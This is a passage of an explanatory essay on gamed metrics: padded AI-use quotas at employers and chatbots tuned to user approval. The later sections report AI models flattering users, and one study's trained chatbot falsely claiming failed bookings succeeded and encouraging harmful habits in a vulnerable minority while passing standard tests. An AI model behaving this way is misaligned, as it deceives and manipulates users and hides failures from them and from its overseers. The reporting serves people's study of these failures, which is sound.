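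After the scandal the bank added checks that are harder for a branch to control. It now automatically emails customers soon after anyone opens an account in their name, which reaches the person who knows best whether the sale was genuine. A banker could defeat this check by entering a false email address, so the bank needs to verify the address. The bank also planned 15,000 to 20,000 site visits a year, or about three for each branch, and hired an outside firm to send in mystery shoppers, who pose as customers. Mystery shoppers can notice when a banker pushes them to open a second savings account, but they can't detect accounts opened for customers who aren't there.

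### What AI dashboards offer as a second measure

Companies that sell AI tools have tended to start with usage metrics. OpenAI tells business customers to "anchor first on adoption metrics" in its guide *Measuring impact and ROI* (2025). In June 2026 the company announced better tracking of use and spending in *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026). Analysts cautioned that the new tools still could not show how the spending led to business benefits, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI adds spend controls and usage analytics to ChatGPT Enterprise*.

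Sellers of AI have since moved towards measuring results. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has presented a framework which holds that counts of licences and active users do not clearly show how much useful work AI is doing. In September, OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) described analytics that combine usage, cost, the tasks people use AI for and "outcome metrics". Whether an outcome metric is better than the Rolling Funding Rate depends on how an employer collects and uses it.

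The easiest second measure is a staff survey. OpenAI suggests asking employees after 60 to 90 days how many hours a week ChatGPT saves them. Worklytics, which sells tools for measuring AI use, reports that ChatGPT's business version now includes such a survey, but notes that the answers are self-reported. A claims handler whose manager also watches an adoption dashboard may not want to answer "none". Anonymity would help, but people can also misjudge how much time they save. OpenAI recommends the survey partly to gather "compelling stories and proof points" that encourage wider use, which is an odd purpose for a measure meant to detect use without value.

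Microsoft has its own figure, called Copilot Assisted Hours, for its Copilot assistant. In *How we measure the value of AI at work*, it advises customers to allow 11 weeks of use before drawing strong conclusions from the number. A figure for hours can check the usage count only if it draws on something besides that count. If software credited six minutes to every query, a handler who typed twenty pointless queries would appear to have saved two hours.

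OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) recommends tracking a more demanding measure, the "cost per accepted outcome". The outcome might be a resolved customer case or a software change that has passed tests and review. The cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. This measure is much closer to what an employer wants than a count of queries is.

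The cost per accepted piece of work resembles the rule that a new account had to hold $100, because the figure depends on who accepts the work. Suppose an insurer spends $2,000 a month on an AI assistant and on checking its work, and its checkers accept 200 claims, so each accepted claim costs $10. If the checkers grow tired and pass another 50 they would once have sent back, the cost falls to $8 and the assistant seems to have improved. The insurer could instead count a claim only if the customer hasn't disputed it within 60 days, and have the complaints department do the counting. Handlers would find that count harder to alter, although they could still neglect to tell customers how to complain.

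Software teams have a wider choice of measures. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), whose title refers to using as many AI tokens as possible, the software founder Ankit Jain advises pairing every measure of activity with one of quality. He suggests tracking how often AI-assisted changes break something (the change failure rate), how much AI-written code people later rewrite, and how long they spend reviewing it. A developer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* described outages that seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, and a token count would have recorded the work behind them only as heavy use.

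The change failure rate is probably the best of these, because customers notice when a service goes down and a team can't easily hide it. But it is a ratio, like the funding rate, so a team can lower it by adding trivial changes. Five failures in 100 changes is 5 per cent, and another 100 changes that can't break anything would bring the rate down to 2.5 per cent. The amount of rewriting falls if programmers leave bad code in place. Review time is the least reliable by itself, since it falls both when the code is easier to check and when reviewers stop reading it.

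Both Jain and Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, warn against using figures about AI use to judge individuals. Jain blames the trouble with token counts on managers who managed performance with a measure meant to get people started. Conaway calls individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, and suggests looking at use by team or by application. The bank's figures support the point about totals, since the division's overall rate of 77 per cent did not show that Florida's was 71.

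Few of these proposals include a rule for what happens after a bad reading. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has what Conaway describes as "circuit breakers", which catch runaway AI agents and flag sudden jumps in daily spending. These can halt activity, but they monitor spending, not quality. OpenAI comes closer to such a rule by advising companies to define "good enough" before they test a model and to test it on representative cases before funding wider use. But a company can still ignore a warning that has no fixed limit attached, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released a model despite some testers' doubts.

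A strict limit in the first month after a company adopts AI might end a useful project. DORA, a group that studies software teams, found that productivity dips for one to three months after adoption and then climbs, according to the podcast notes *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026).

Most of this advice comes from companies with something to sell. OpenAI and Microsoft sell the assistants, Worklytics sells the measurement, and DORA, for which Conaway writes, is part of Google Cloud, which also sells AI tools. A seller can be trusted to count queries, since it bills for them, but it benefits from a generous definition of a successful outcome. Conaway's main recommendation is to judge AI by the delivery measures a software team already has. This is less open to the objection because those measures existed before the purchase, so the team can compare the figures from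 before and after.

Viktor Farcic, one of the podcast's hosts, doubts that any of this will work, because he thinks every technical metric gets gamed. Wells Fargo's bankers did get around the funding rule, the bill-payment rule and the surveys. But in each case they had an incentive and the means to do so, and an employer can withhold at least one of those. The insurer could have someone outside the claims department reopen 50 randomly chosen claims each month and judge whether the handlers had settled them correctly. No handler's pay would depend on the result, and a bad month would halt any increase in the target for AI use. This would be slow and cost more than a dashboard, since a person has to read the claims.

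## What happens when employers set targets for staff use of AI

An employer that set no target for AI use would have less need for costly checks like this. If any target makes staff pad their figures, employers may do better without one. But if the trouble starts only when the target is too high, a modest target could get people to try a useful tool while wasting little of their time. One company has used both a high target and a lower one, and it recorded everything its staff typed.

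### A company that required 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company with about 9,000 workers, which they call MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025 the company gave everyone outside production access to an AI assistant that could draw on its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, which had been scattered across several systems. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use the assistant to put together a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of the 40 to 60 minutes it took to search by hand.

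By the end of March only 14.8 per cent of employees had submitted a query to it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month, or nine or ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay or 7 per cent of the part that depended on performance.

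The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once rose from 46 per cent at the end of April to 59.1 per cent at the end of June. About two in five had still never used it after three months under the rule, despite the threat of a fine.

A figure for people who have *ever* used a tool can only go up, because someone who tried the assistant once in April still counts in June. Many employees did come back to it, though the company was still requiring them to. Gong and colleagues analysed monthly records running to December, and in about 54 per cent of them the employee had submitted at least one query.

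The pattern of use suggests that many employees were working to the target. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Someone who opens an assistant only when it helps might submit 140 queries one month and 260 the next. The assistant's screen showed each employee a running total, and many evidently stopped when it reached 200. Use also rose towards the end of the month, from about 3 per cent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7 or 8 per cent on each of the last few days.

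Under the 200 target, 31 per cent of queries were low quality, meaning that they exactly repeated one the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work. The researchers had the full text of every query and used a language model to classify whether each was about work. On a sample of 1,000, its classifications closely matched those of three human readers. The researchers' examples of off-task queries include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

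The 31 per cent figure is only a rough measure of gaming. It may be too high, because people ask chatbots about dinner even when they have no quota, and they sometimes repeat a question hoping for a better answer. It may also be too low. An employee who changed one word before resending a query would escape the test for repeats, and a question about a medical device counts as good even if she asked it only to raise her total.

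### What changed when the company halved the target

After three months, branches told headquarters that their staff found 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters agreed and lowered the requirement to 100 in July, without looking at what people had been typing.

Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took it as a suggestion or waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the lower target in July and eight more by December. The other 15 enforced the old target for the rest of the year.

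This muddle allowed the researchers to compare employees under the two targets in the same month. Suppose average use falls from 110 queries to 75 in a branch that switches to the lower target, and from 100 to 95 over the same period in a branch still on the old one. Judging by the second branch, use in the first would have fallen by 5 anyway, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all 42 branches.

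The researchers estimate that the lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent of the average. About 26 of those queries, roughly 90 per cent, were low quality. Work-related queries that weren't repeats fell by only 2.7, too little to distinguish from no change. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job, such as a question about a particular product for a particular customer, rose by 11.5 a month. The researchers could measure individual performance only for sales staff, just over 500 people, whose monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

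People still aimed at the new number, but it constrained fewer of them.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who stopped exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who went more than 10 per cent past it | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were low quality | 31% | 18% |

The averages combine two groups of employees who responded differently. Those who had been finishing at or near the old target of 200 cut about 39 low-quality queries a month, but they also cut about 20 that looked like real work. Those 20 were about a third of the queries they dropped, and nobody can tell from the query logs whether they had needed the answers. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer low-quality queries and 14 more work-related ones, so their total hardly changed.

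Employees who had tried the assistant in March, before anyone required it, reduced their low-quality queries by more than other staff did. Even staff who had shown some interest in the tool had apparently been padding their totals.

### How far to trust the sales figure

A 7 per cent rise in sales is surprisingly large for the time saved. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month under the lower target. Even at two minutes each, that frees one hour out of perhaps 160 working hours a month.

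The researchers' data also support this. Each extra low-quality query in a month was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales, so 28 fewer would predict a gain of about 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may also have used the assistant better, or that less of a rush at the end of the month left more time for customers. Either is possible, and the second could matter a good deal if salespeople close many orders in the last week. But something else may have improved in the branches that switched.

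The estimated gain of 7 per cent is imprecise because the sales staff worked in only eight branches, and the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. Some gain is still likely. The result held up when the researchers left out each branch in turn. They also randomly reassigned the switching dates among the branches 1,000 times, and hardly any of these versions produced effects as large as the real dates did.

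The fall in padding is much better established. It still appears when the researchers use a different statistical method, and when they exclude the month of the switch or employees who left. The 90 per cent figure is less certain. When they allow each branch to have its own trend over time, low-quality queries make up about 73 per cent of the decline, and work-related queries fall by 8.7 a month instead of 2.7.

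The company also did not choose at random which branches switched. A branch that promptly passed on good news from headquarters may have been better run in other ways. Gong and colleagues found no significant differences between the two sets of branches beforehand, and use had followed similar trends in both. With only 42 branches, though, a moderate difference could easily be missed. Employees in the branches that switched had averaged 88 queries a month beforehand, against 67 in those that never did.

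The study has no comparison group for the rise from 14.8 to 59.1 per cent, because the company imposed the 200 target everywhere at once. The assistant was only a month old, and some staff would have started using it anyway. Still, 31 per cent of the workforce used it for the first time in the month after the order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The study also can't show what would have happened if the company had dropped the target, since every branch had one from April to December. It does show that halving the target removed a great deal of the padding, but not all of it. This roughly fits the model of the banker's bonus, in which a small reward for a flawed count produces some junk and a larger one produces more. On this evidence, having any target does some harm, but the level of the target makes a large difference.

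### Leaderboards, where nobody has done enough

Several American technology companies ranked their staff by how much AI they used, rather than setting a minimum. A ranking has no level at which people can stop, as they can once they reach a minimum.

The best-known ranking was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The news site The Information first reported on it in the spring of 2026. Gergely quotes the site's finding in *The Pulse* that Meta's staff had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or over 500 million words. Since nobody could read that much in a month, most of it must have come from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can run all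 night.

Those tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. Meta presumably pays less, but Gergely thinks the bill could still have exceeded $100 million. Engineers at Meta told him that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, and that many developers ran agents that achieved little or nothing. He concludes that much of the spending was senseless. He may be right, but he spoke to only a few engineers, and nobody has sorted Meta's tokens into useful and useless ones, as Gong and colleagues did with the queries.

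Meta took the leaderboard down within days of the report. One long-serving engineer suspected that the company had wanted heavy use all along, because records of engineers working with AI can help train Meta's own coding models. If this guess is correct, some of the apparent waste had a purpose that the staff didn't know about.

Amazon's ranking, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were setting AI agents to work on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, adds that Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their performance reviews. Several employees worried that managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

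Amazon shut the ranking down the same month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that he defended the "good intentions" behind the dashboard but said it had created extra costs. Amazon said the dashboard had never been a formal or approved tool.

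Employees may inflate their AI use as much from fear of ranking last as from ambition to rank first. A software engineer at Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, told Gergely that they weren't trying to top it but didn't want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security, so they asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and had the AI build prototypes of features nobody was going to use.

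Developers at Salesforce, a business software company, had a small display on their screens showing their own AI spending and the minimum the company expected. The minimum was a total of $170 a month across two coding tools. Developers could also look up any colleague's spending, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it.

If everyone does this, the average climbs without any manager raising the target. Suppose it starts at $170 and everyone aims for 5 per cent more than last month's average. After a year it is about $305, even if nobody has found a new use for AI. At Wells Fargo, false sales could raise the next goal only once planners had added their percentage to last year's sales, but staff who can all see each other's spending can produce the same effect without a planner.

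### The case for pushing people to use AI

Defenders of targets can point to MedTech Corp, where only 14.8 per cent of staff used a free tool in its first month, even though it could save a salesperson half an hour or more before a hospital visit. Learning a new tool takes effort, and some employees may fear that showing how well it works will put their own jobs at risk. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. He also said that Amazon's ranking didn't sound healthy. The two views are consistent, because a push to use AI can be necessary and still be badly designed.

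Some executives think the gains outweigh the waste. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Forbes that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. "It's like, this is easy money," he said. If he is right about that engineer, a company could tolerate a lot of padded usage to find a few more like him. But an outstanding engineer is probably better than most at directing a team of AI agents, so his results don't show what an average colleague would achieve with the same budget.

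Amazon has made a broader argument in a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) made public in October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls measures such as token use "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", but it still defends them. Long-term results take time to appear and are hard to separate from everything else going on, and Amazon has found that its usage figures "correlate well" with the outputs it cares about. Part of its explanation is that the teams that have embraced AI the most are delivering more.

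That correlation is a good reason to look at the figures but a weaker reason to set targets for them. Able, well-run teams may adopt new tools sooner. If so, pushing a struggling team to use more tokens won't make it able or well run. According to the memo itself, the measures could do harm "if used as a target instead of a measure".

The memo's advice to managers fits that warning quite well. It tells them to look at the 10% of their staff or teams who use AI least, to find out why, and the 10% who use it most, to check whether they are delivering more as a result. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document the reasons and tell a manager, because "that is a finding, not a failing". Under this rule, the claims handler with only twenty questions worth asking could say so instead of inventing ten more, though she might not dare to. The memo also says that engineers may appropriately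 consider usage figures when they think about their careers, which suggests that the Amazon employees who doubted the company's assurances in May had some reason to.

Defenders' favourite example is Shopify, which built a token leaderboard in 2025 and openly celebrated the heaviest users. According to Gergely, this encouraged developers to try AI tools when the tools were less capable and many people were still only experimenting. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asked the top spenders what they were working on, so anyone using tokens just for show would have found it awkward to answer. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing to top it.

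Thawar also found it more useful to look at who had the highest cost per token than at who had spent the most overall. Those with the highest cost per token were doing in-depth work that others could learn from. Even so, in September 2026 Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work to review.

The argument from inertia is strongest in the first weeks. At MedTech Corp, 31.2 per cent of employees used the assistant for the first time in April, 9.1 per cent in May and about 4 per cent in June. A target can get each person to try the tool only once, but the padding continues every month the target lasts. This suggests setting a high target for a month or two at most, then a lower one or none. Even a lower target may bring in some holdouts. Gong and colleagues found a brief increase in first-time use when branches switched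 to a target of 100, perhaps because that number looked manageable.

A report co-written by Arvind Karunakaran, who studies organisations at Stanford University, found that requiring staff to use AI may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to "mindlessly check the box". Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays his findings from the Washington Post. He recommends presenting AI as a way to build skills and encouraging staff to share what has worked. The same article cites a survey in which more than half of employees said they had less say than they would like over new technology at work.

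### What employers were doing by the end of 2026

The fashion for heavy use faded within months, mainly because of the cost. In the spring Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, had said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their staff's use of AI.

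ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (July 2026) describes how the costs surprised companies. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, gave the example of a firm that spends $200 a month on tokens for each of its 20,000 developers, a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. She said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In August, TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reported that some Microsoft employees had been spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month.

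A spending cap limits the bill, but it doesn't measure whether the use below the cap is worth anything. If the limit is $500, one developer can spend all of it on prototypes that nobody wants, while a colleague who could have put $5,000 to good use has to stop at $500.

Targets have survived in other forms. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon wants more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. If a single use counts, a developer who doesn't want AI can meet the target in a minute. Gaming the target this way would waste little time, but it means that reaching 80 per cent would be poor evidence of how much AI was helping. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate with pointless tasks, if the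 company can reliably judge which code is useful.

Slashdot's November summary of the Washington Post report said that some workplaces still required employees to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Some annual reviews also cover AI. According to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves. This at least avoids basing pay on employees' own estimates of the hours they saved.

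### Why these employers changed course sooner than the bank

MedTech Corp cut its target three months after imposing it. Meta removed its leaderboard within days of the bad publicity, and Amazon removed Kirorank the same month. Wells Fargo ended its sales goals twelve years after the investigator recommended lowering them in a memorandum.

The most important reason is probably who bore the cost. The false accounts cost Wells Fargo very little until the scandal broke. When an employee gives an AI agent pointless work, the employer pays for the computing and the employee's time, so executives notice a large loss without an auditor or a newspaper exposing it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, cites an Axios report about a company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it hadn't limited its employees' use.

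When branches at MedTech Corp said the target was too demanding, managers believed them and acted on the complaints, whereas senior leaders at Wells Fargo tended to treat such complaints as haggling. MedTech Corp's managers could believe their branches more easily because lowering the required number of queries did not reduce revenue or disappoint investors.

Its oversight was otherwise unimpressive. Headquarters had the text of every query and could have found the wedding speeches in an afternoon, but it didn't look before deciding. Then it announced the new target so loosely that more than a third of the branches went on enforcing the old one. The company corrected its mistake quickly because the people who disliked the target could say so and had little to fear from it. A formal warning and a fine of 2 per cent of a month's pay are mild compared with losing a job.

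For companies that sell AI, the difference from the bank is smaller. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the technology they urge their staff to use, and that they tell investors demand uses up their AI chips as fast as they can deploy them. If padding by their own employees made up much of that demand, investors would be relying on an inflated number, as they did with the cross-sell ratio. Luria doubts that it does. He thinks most spending on AI models comes from real purchases by consumers and businesses, and doesn't think these companies account for a disproportionate share of it.

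Trying to meet a target for AI use can also harm customers. Repeating yesterday's query doesn't affect them, and neither does building a prototype that is then thrown away. But a claims handler who is short of her thirty queries on a Friday afternoon could ask the assistant to assess a difficult claim that she would normally have worked through herself, and accept its answer without checking. The dashboard would count that as work-related use, even if a mistake in the answer harmed the customer.

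## What happens when AI products are tuned to approval and return visits

A product dashboard can be misleading even when nobody is knowingly gaming a metric, the way a claims handler does when she uses an AI assistant only to reach her quota. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that praised bad ideas and encouraged rash decisions, partly because users had sincerely liked it in tests.

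Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. If it can arise without anyone cheating, honest staff and reachable targets won't be enough to prevent it.

### How ratings change a chatbot

An AI company trains a language model first on a vast amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in reinforcement learning the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

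Small differences in what users like can add up over many rounds of training. Suppose the homework chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 flatter the pupil and 900 are candid. Pupils give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of the flattering answers and 50 per cent of the candid ones, or 60 and 450 answers. The company trains each new version to imitate the answers that got a thumbs-up. The next version therefore learns from those 510 answers, and its share of flattering answers rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent.

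| Rounds of training | Answers that flatter | Answers that get a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 22% | 52% |
| 10 | 41% | 54% |
| 20 | 81% | 58% |

This chatbot would flatter pupils without anyone having asked it to, and the company's dashboard would show steady progress. The example assumes that pupils never tire of praise, and real training is more complicated, but training still pushes towards flattery whenever users prefer it even slightly. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for language models designed around people's well-being, describes a similar process in which models learn to equate supporting a person with endorsing that person's beliefs when ratings reward affirmation.

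Companies combine several signals when they train a model, so which answer the training favours depends on how much weight each signal gets. Imagine that an accuracy signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal based on thumbs-ups gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If accuracy counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the accuracy scores are the same.

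Before releasing a new version, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which a random sample of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. The random assignment makes the test reliable for finding out which version people prefer or return to, but the test doesn't measure whether that version was better for them. If a company builds ten versions and releases the one with the most return visits, it may pick the most flattering one, even if it never used thumbs-up ratings in training.

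### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

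The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

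Users soon complained. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the Sunday, two days after the release, the company changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

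OpenAI's short first account of the flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account of 2 May put more of the blame on how the changes had combined and on the decision to release them. Neither account gives the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

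OpenAI already had a written rule against this behaviour. Fortune pointed out at the time that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, stated that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Wells Fargo had similarly promised to start with what the customer needs. As at the bank, the numbers had more influence on OpenAI's release than the written rule did.

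### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. It reports that by April the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. Four employees said that the version OpenAI released, called HH internally, had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

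OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but according to the employees, somebody had identified the problem before the release.

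The restored version was also too flattering. It dated from late March, and OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted in a public post that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less. OpenAI had taken only days to withdraw the flattery that people laughed at. It left the milder form in place for months, and most of the people who liked that form had no reason to complain.

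### Chatbots that Meta tuned for engagement

Meta has been more open about using engagement as a goal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They write that most AI assistants are designed to be knowledgeable and helpful, whereas these characters are meant for entertainment and company, and that there is no agreed test of good company. Meta's developers aimed to increase how widely and how deeply people engaged with the characters.

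Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. If the test counts days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7, and Meta averages these scores over everyone in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all. Depth alone can mislead. If five people chat for 10 minutes a week and five for 60, the average is 35 minutes, and it rises to 60 if the light users all leave. Breadth would fall, because the people who left would score zero.

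Since a company can't run an A/B test on every sentence, the developers trained other models to predict which answers people would find engaging. These models learned mainly from paid annotators, who compared pairs of answers. The developers also tried to predict users' behaviour, such as giving an emoji or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They kept two of these signals, continuing and giving a thumbs-up, to help choose training examples.

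Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and tested each for a week. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. An 8.8 per cent gain in breadth would take someone from chatting on three days a week to about 3.3.

Version 12 was the exception. The predicting model rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons drawn from user conversations, an unusually high score, but real users engaged no more widely and slightly less deeply. Training had produced answers that scored well with the model but did not please the people it was supposed to represent. Nie and colleagues now treat any score above 65 per cent as a warning sign. They also watch for superficial ways of raising the score, such as longer answers or more emojis.

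These are good precautions against a false rise in engagement, but they don't establish whether a real rise is good for the person chatting. Meta screened the characters separately for unsafe content, but it also counted a "preachy" tone as a fault. That is reasonable if a character lectures people who came for a joke, but a reply telling a man he owes his sister an apology might also count as preachy.

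### An experiment in training on users' ratings

Before the ChatGPT episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what such training can do to a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with a small Meta model that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

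In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to try to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to indulge, such as drug use, and it learned to encourage them.

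The researchers then tried a more realistic mix of users. Only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to fix the problem partly failed. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but did more to steer users away from making them. Similarly, when Wells Fargo began to check for empty accounts, its bankers moved money into them. The bankers knew they were evading a check, whereas the chatbot's training simply favoured whatever answers still earned good ratings.

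Williams and colleagues wrote the rules their simulated users followed when giving ratings, and admit that some were unrealistic. Their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness in users' ratings if there is one. It does not show whether real people reward flattery, which later researchers have tested directly.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot told to treat their actions as justified, and half got one told to treat them as unjustified. The first group rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher than the second group did, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent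 higher.

Participants were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a further experiment in the version published in *Science* under the same title. They told some participants that the reply came from a person, but this made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

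The gap in ratings may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the flattering chatbot was compared with one that was instructed to find fault. People who have just been told that they behaved badly may rate the answer lower, and a neutral chatbot might have been rated higher. The experiment also used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. People may also say they would use a chatbot again and then not return to it.

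In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

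More flattery doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to flatter, either mildly or heavily. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version stuck to the correct answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 per cent, and the heavily flattering version 8.7 per cent.

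About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

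The ordinary model was already agreeable, so the flattering versions may have had little approval left to gain. These results give a company that tunes for satisfaction a clear reason not to make its chatbot more candid, but only a weak reason to make it more flattering. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, however, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences that an A/B test on many users would detect. OpenAI's own test of HH did favour a more flattering version, at least until a wider public tried it.

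Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, one focus-group participant warned the others about "glazing", slang for flattery. Even participants who recognised open flattery felt drawn to it.

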